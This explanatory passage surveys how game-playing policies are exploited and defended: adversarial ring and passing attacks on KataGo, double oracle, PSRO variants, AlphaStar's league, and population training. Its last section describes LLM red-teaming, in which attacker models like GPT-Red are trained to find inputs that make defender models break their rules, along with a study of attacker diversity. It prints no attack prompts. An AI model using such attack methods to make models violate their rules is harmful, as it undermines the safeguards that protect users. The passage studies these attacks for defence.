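These results don't show that ordinary self-play made KataGo more vulnerable over time. A proper test would train new attackers, each given the same amount of training, against checkpoints from throughout KataGo's training run. Neither study reports such a test.

The final ring attacker did well against the latest network but poorly against a very early checkpoint. This doesn't show that the network became more vulnerable with training, because attackers that trained against the early checkpoint quickly learned to beat it. When Wang and colleagues looked at games from the final attacker's training, they found that the early network made many defensive moves even when it was far ahead. These moves often saved its groups by accident.

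The same problem affects comparisons between later checkpoints. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against the latest network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training. Each attacker did better against the network it had trained against. This suggests that the two networks had different weaknesses, but it doesn't show which was easier to exploit.

Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the weakness the gift attack exploits does not seem to be new. The attacker did best against recent networks, probably because it had specialised in leading the December 2023 network into those positions.

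Training seems to have reduced the passing weakness. Without search, the checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a script that played random legal moves. The most successful script against the latest network played random moves near the edge of the board, and won 45% of games when KataGo played Black. When KataGo couldn't pass too early, both networks lost to the scripts only occasionally, if at all. These scripts can't show how training affected the ring weakness.

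### Did the attacker have an unfair advantage?

The ring attacker had unlimited queries to KataGo's network and played about a million training games against an opponent that couldn't adapt. This access is appropriate for measuring exploitability, because exploitability is defined against a fixed policy and a perfect exploiter would have even more information about that policy. Attacking a private program that kept learning would be harder, so the attack may overstate the risk to programs that attackers can't copy.

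Access also matters more for finding the weakness than for using it. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either and used KataGo's network to predict their moves. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People can use the attack much more reliably. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

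Another objection is that these positions hardly ever occur in real games. That is a good reason not to worry about how KataGo does against people who play normally. The program had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

The objection is strongest for the passing trick, which depends on computer scoring. Human players would normally agree on which stones were dead before counting the score. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play, so passing was still an error under those rules. The ring attack doesn't depend on the scoring difference, because the attacker captures the stones.

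A position that almost never appears in self-play can appear in nearly every game once an opponent has learned how to produce it, so its rarity doesn't protect the program. The ring attacker starts from an empty board and plays only legal moves, and KataGo builds the ring itself.

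## Does training against many opponents make a policy harder to exploit?

KataGo's self-play opponent shared its blind spots, so neither player attacked a ring in those games. A policy can instead train against a population, meaning a set of separately trained policies, some of which might attack in ways that a copy never would. This makes the policy harder to exploit in some games, but by less than one would expect from the number of opponents.

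Some methods use the population only as training opponents and deploy a single policy. Double oracle and related methods deploy a mixture of the whole population, and their convergence guarantees apply only to that mixture.

### Double oracle

Double oracle dates from 2003 and works in games small enough to solve exactly:

1. Give each player a small set of strategies, perhaps only one.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may choose only from their sets. The solution is an equilibrium mixture over each set.
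3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, allowing any strategy in the full game.
4. Add the best responses to the sets and return to step 2. Stop when neither player has anything new to add.

At that point no strategy in the full game beats either mixture, so the pair is an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the procedure has to add every move before it stops:

| Moves in the population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Exploitability | Best response |
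|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | 0 | Nothing new |

Doubling the population from one move to two brings no protection at all. All of it arrives with scissors.

As in fictitious play, the reward that the newest best responses earn measures the exploitability of the mixtures they trained against, so the run is finished when that reward reaches zero.

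### Policy-space response oracles

Large games don't allow exact best responses. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with policies trained by reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start each player with one policy that moves at random.
2. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and record the average rewards in a table.
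3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only decision is which policy to use, and compute a mixture for each player.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, one per game.
5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing entries of the table and return to step 3.

Step 3 can use any rule for choosing the mixture, and several familiar methods turn out to be special cases:

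| Who the new policy trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The opponent that is learning at the same time | Independent learning, as in ordinary self-play |
| The most recent finished policy | Repeated best responses |
| All finished policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of finished policies | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained against the equilibrium mixture won't learn to handle parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, a problem also seen in Go. They therefore give every policy in the population at least a small chance of being selected, however badly it scores in the table.

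PSRO also requires a lot of computation. With 50 policies per player, the table has 2,500 entries, and each entry needs enough games to give a reliable average. Every new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game.

The output of training is the mixture of policies, not the newest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest policy stays fully exploitable throughout training, as it does in fictitious play, so deploying it alone gives none of the mixture's protection.

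### When a larger population is easier to exploit

Double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, but in large games researchers nearly always stop PSRO before it does. The mixture they get can be easier to exploit than the one they started with. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game that has three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2 points, and A draws with C.

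Suppose both players start with only A. The best response to A is B, which earns 1. In the restricted game with only A and B, double oracle puts all its weight on B because B beats A. But C earns 2 against B, so exploitability has doubled.

This happened because nobody in the restricted game plays C. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes fixing this by restricting only one player at a time. Each player chooses the mixture of its own policies that does best against an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. With A and B available, that means playing A two thirds of the time and B one third. B and C each earn 2/3 against this mixture. C would earn more if the mixture had more weight on B, and B would earn more if it had less.

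| Population | Double oracle's mixture | Exploitability | Anytime mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| A, B | B | 2 | 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 2/3 |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

The two papers add exploitability over both players, so their figures are twice as large.

Exploitability can't rise under the anytime rule, because each round uses the least exploitable mixture of the population, and the population only grows, so last round's mixture is still available. Under double oracle, exploitability can rise. In a version of the game with ten strategies, McAleer and colleagues found that it rose in every round except the last.

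The anytime rule needs an opponent who can use the whole game, and in a large game nobody can compute one. Anytime PSRO approximates it by training such an opponent with reinforcement learning while the mixture adjusts:

1. Start with equal weight on each policy in the population.
2. Train the opponent a little against the current mixture.
3. Shift the mixture's weight towards the policies that do well against that opponent, using a no-regret method such as multiplicative weights.
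4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, then add the trained opponent to the other player's population.

This method uses the same number of games as PSRO. If the opponent were always an exact best response, exploitability could rise by no more than a small margin set by the error in the mixture. In practice, opponents are only approximate best responses, so the guarantee doesn't hold. In tests on games such as Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, exploitability mostly fell from round to round, but in a tiny version of Battleship it fluctuated more than under PSRO. McAleer and colleagues suspect that the Battleship rounds were too short for the mixture to settle.

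They also measured how each method's mixture did against a fixed opponent that moved at random as training went on, which few studies of exploitability report. In Liar's Dice and a small Battleship game, mixtures that earned more against this opponent were roughly the less exploitable ones. In rock-paper-scissors repeated four times, the reward gave no information about exploitability. Every method did equally well, because random play is an equilibrium there and no strategy can beat it on average. The comparison covers only mixtures produced by population methods, so it doesn't settle how the two rewards change in ordinary self-play.

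### Adding a policy that randomises

A population may need many deterministic policies to represent a simple strategy. In a rock-paper-scissors game with 50 moves where the equilibrium is to play every move equally often, double oracle has to add all 50 moves to its population. A single network could represent the same equilibrium by giving each move a probability of 1/50.

McAleer and colleagues use this idea in Self-Play PSRO. While the opponent trains against the mixture, an extra policy trains against the opponent, and the mixture can include the extra policy while it is still training. At the end of the round, the method averages everything the extra policy played into a single randomised policy and adds it to the population along with the usual best response.

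In Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors, exploitability fell much faster than with either PSRO or the anytime version, often from the first round. After five rounds of repeated rock-paper-scissors, the mixture gave far more weight to the averaged policies than to the best responses. So much of this population's protection against exploitation came from self-play with averaging, the same technique that made neural fictitious self-play work in poker.

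The method's extra policy keeps changing, which makes the mixture harder to learn, and exploitability can level off higher than with anytime PSRO or even slowly rise again. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to anytime PSRO late in training, but they have no principled way to time the switch. When they kept the extra policy but went back to PSRO's ordinary mixture, exploitability rose sharply during parts of training in two of the games.

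### League training

The StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a looser scheme called league training. The 2019 paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describes a league with three kinds of member:

- Main agents are the policies meant for use. They play against current main agents and against saved members of the league, and they meet the opponents that beat them more often.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents. They don't need to be good at StarCraft in general, and a strategy that wins by surprise is enough.
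- League exploiters look for weaknesses shared across the whole league.

The league regularly saves frozen copies of all three and periodically restarts the exploiters so that they search for new weaknesses. In effect, the researchers' test for exploitability also supplies training games. Ordinary self-play would discard a strategy that works only against one policy's mistake, but the exploiters are trained to find such strategies.

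The paper tested how much the choice of opponents matters in a simplified setting with main agents only. It compared four schemes: plain self-play, uniform sampling of past versions, sampling weighted towards difficult past versions, and an equal mix of self-play and the weighted sampling. It reported each agent's Elo rating and its worst win rate against any past version. Plain self-play came close behind the mixed scheme in Elo and well ahead of uniform sampling, but its worst win rate against past versions was the lowest of the four. The mixed scheme did well on both measures.

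A policy can have a higher average win rate against past versions and still be easier to exploit. Suppose one policy beats nine past versions 90% of the time and a tenth only 20% of the time. If it plays each version equally often, it wins 83% of its games. Another policy that beats all ten 70% of the time has a lower average, but an opponent who can choose which past version to play can hold the first policy to a 20% win rate, while the second still wins 70% of its games.

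A low worst win rate against past versions is a sign of forgetting. It also puts a lower bound on exploitability, since an exploiter could copy the past version that does best against the final policy. A high worst win rate is weaker evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, because no past version was trained to beat it. The AlphaStar comparison therefore supports mixing in old opponents to protect against old strategies, but it is much weaker evidence that this protects against new ones.

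Fighting games are a harder test because the researchers did train new opponents. Ding (2026) devotes a chapter of the thesis *Reinforcement Learning* to FightLadder, the 2024 benchmark described earlier. The researchers trained agents for a two-player version of Street Fighter by several methods, including population training, and then trained exploiters against the frozen agents. They concluded that it is difficult to train a non-exploitable agent for this game without human knowledge or demonstrations. Population training evidently does not guarantee that an agent will be hard to exploit in a fast video game. Measuring how much it helps would require comparing how well exploiters do against agents trained by each method.

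### Population size and the cost of an attack

Czempin and Gleave studied the simplest kind of population, in which one policy, the protagonist, trains against n opponents. The opponents train against the frozen protagonist, then the protagonist trains against the frozen opponents, and so on. All use PPO and the same network design, and the opponents differ only in their random starting weights. Afterwards the researchers discard the opponents, freeze the protagonist and train new attackers against it.

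Training against many opponents was meant to address a failure in earlier work, which had tried to harden a policy by training it further against one attacker. The policy learned to beat that attacker, but repeating the attack produced another attacker that succeeded, much as in Go.

The first game was Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Self-play victims trained for 25 million steps, and attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to overtake them. When victims trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, attackers generally needed longer as the population grew. They needed almost twice as much training against victims from the population of 80 as against self-play victims, though the results were noisy and each increase in population size added less training time than the one before.

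Training against a population took far more steps than self-play because each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist. The largest population, with 80 opponents, used about 2 billion steps, 81 times as many as self-play. No attacker trained for more than 50 million steps, yet on average attackers eventually beat the hardened victims. Relative to the defender's training, an attack therefore took fewer steps against the largest population (at most about 2.5% of the defender's total) than against self-play (up to 60%).

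With longer training, attackers got better against the population's protagonists, but their average reward against self-play victims declined after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the more robust method. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the attackers' training was unstable, which is the natural explanation because an attacker can always go back to its best checkpoint. Self-play victims also varied a lot, and some were hard to attack even without a defence.

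Training against many opponents helped much more in the second game, Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. At first the researchers couldn't find a successful attack on policies trained by self-play. They then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. Attacks worked when there were 50 or 100 possible messages, but not when there were 10. A perfect policy would ignore the messages, but self-play evidently hadn't taught the victims to do that.

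Training against just two opponents removed most of the policy's exploitability, though it tripled the amount of training required. An attacker with as much training as its victim did little better than an ordinary self-play opponent, and one with twice as much training gained only a small advantage. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents instead of two brought no clear improvement.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that the useful population size depends on how many broad strategies a game has, which is small in Simple Push and larger in Laser Tag. How the opponents are trained may matter as much as how many there are. If a protagonist favours rock in rock-paper-scissors, every opponent trained to beat it would learn paper, and the protagonist would learn no more from 80 of them than from one. Random starting weights can lead opponents to different strategies in a game with many ways to win, but the method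 doesn't require them to differ. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training opponents to differ from one another might reduce the number needed.

### One random opponent as a remedy

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) argues for the smallest possible population of opponents. In this game, two agents paint tiles on a 10x10 grid, and the one holding more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained a separate PPO network for each side and tested one of them against an opponent that moves at random. The remedy was to replace the learning opponent with the random one in a fifth of training games.

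| Training | Win rate in self-play | Win rate against random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Learning opponent only, after 8,000 games | Near 50% | 73.5% |
| Same run, after 12,000 games | Near 50% | 21.6% |
| A fifth of games against random moves, mean of ten runs | 50% to 67% | 77.1% |
| Same, but without rescaling the network's inputs | 97% to 100% late in training | 12.6% |

In the first run, the self-play win rate did not reflect the collapse because the two networks were changing together and neither pulled ahead. The contrast is greater in the last row, where the training figure looked like complete success.

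The collapse gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because random play beat it in roughly three quarters of the games or more and a best response would do at least as well. It doesn't show that exploitability had risen. The policy was beating random play after 8,000 games, but those wins don't measure how it would have done against an exploiter. Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two specialised policies, which can't be right if the payoff is winning or losing. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even against any opponent, including random play.

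The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the rise in win rate from 21.6% to 77.1% suggests. The test opponent was the one added to training, so the higher win rate isn't evidence that the policy is robust to new opponents. The collapse comes from a single run, and win rates in the ten runs with the remedy ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. The failed run in the last row had also played a fifth of its games against random moves, so the remedy wasn't sufficient by itself.

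The training settings could also explain the collapse. The entropy coefficient was 0.01, well below the range that worked best for PPO in the hidden-move board games. That range may not apply here because the games are so different, but Singh didn't test stronger regularisation, so weak regularisation could have contributed. The reward was also only loosely tied to winning. An agent received 0.5 for locking a tile and 1 for winning the game, so it could gain reward by locking many tiles and still lose.

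One independent researcher's work still supports a useful warning that a policy can keep a steady win rate in self-play while losing to an opponent that plays random moves. Testing the policy against even one outside opponent would reveal this.

### Language models that attack and defend

Developers have begun to use similar training on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. An attacker model searches for inputs that make a defender model break its rules, and the defender learns to resist them. Because the defender also has to complete its ordinary task, the rewards needn't sum to zero, so the exploitability formula doesn't carry over. The distinction between familiar and new opponents still applies.

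*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied set of defenders. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders, especially ones that were robust in different ways, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

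A learner rewarded only for winning can be expected to narrow its play, because against a fixed opponent a single reliable strategy can earn as much reward as a varied repertoire. Adding a second defender that resists that strategy rewards the attacker for finding another. However, Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the runs with one defender. They compare how varied the attacker's strategies are, and don't report whether a defender trained in a group is harder to beat than one trained alone.

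Their other results on defenders are encouraging. In controlled runs, a defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily during self-play and ended higher than it did in training against attackers that didn't learn. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against nearly all saved versions of the defender, which is some evidence against cycling.

GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attempts in one set of unfamiliar scenarios. But GPT-Red had only trained against models up to GPT-5.5. Measuring the equivalent of testing reward would require training an attacker further against a frozen GPT-5.6, and that attacker might succeed considerably more often.

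In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much attackers' diversity fell during training. Each of three runs trained one attacker and one defender together, using publicly downloadable models. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between numerical summaries of the attacker's different attempts at the same goal. After 24 updates, the attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while the share of goals on which the first attempt succeeded against the original defender rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%.

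The decline wasn't steady. In two runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, and measurements taken a third and two thirds of the way through didn't meet the study's standard for a reduction. Part of the later drop may come from length, since the attacks got longer and long texts tend to score as more alike. After accounting for length, the attackers kept 68% to 72% of their diversity. Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results, so the reported margins of error are narrower than they should be.

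More importantly for the case for populations, every run had only one attacker and one defender. The results are consistent with what OpenAI observed, but without a comparison against several defenders, or against one that doesn't learn, the study can't show that having only one opponent caused the narrowing.

### Whether the population is worth its cost

Regularisation is worth trying first because increasing the entropy bonus changes only one training setting and adds almost no compute, whereas training a population multiplies compute by roughly the number of policies. In the hidden-move board games, where every method had the same total number of steps, tuned PPO with one policy was far less exploitable than PSRO in most cases. Splitting a fixed number of steps among many policies leaves each of them poorly trained, and a mixture of weak policies can still be easy to beat.

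That comparison doesn't settle whether populations help. It used basic PSRO, without the anytime rule or policies that randomise, both of which helped a great deal in small games. The evidence in favour of populations is also limited, because Czempin and Gleave compared theirs only with ordinary self-play that used a fraction of the compute. Nobody in these studies gave a well-regularised single policy as much compute as the whole population and then trained equally strong exploiters against both. Until someone does, it is hard to credit the population with protection that more training or a better entropy setting might have provided.

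Regularisation and training against more opponents also address different faults. Regularisation stops a policy from cycling through strategies as it and its opponent adapt to each other, which is most of the problem when the best strategy is to choose among actions with the right probabilities. It can't teach a policy to handle situations missing from its training, such as a message it has never received or a ring of stones it has never had to defend. Training against an opponent that produces those situations can, and the Simple Push results show that one extra opponent may be enough when little is missing. In Go much more was missing, and KataGo kept losing to new attackers after it had learned to beat the old ones.
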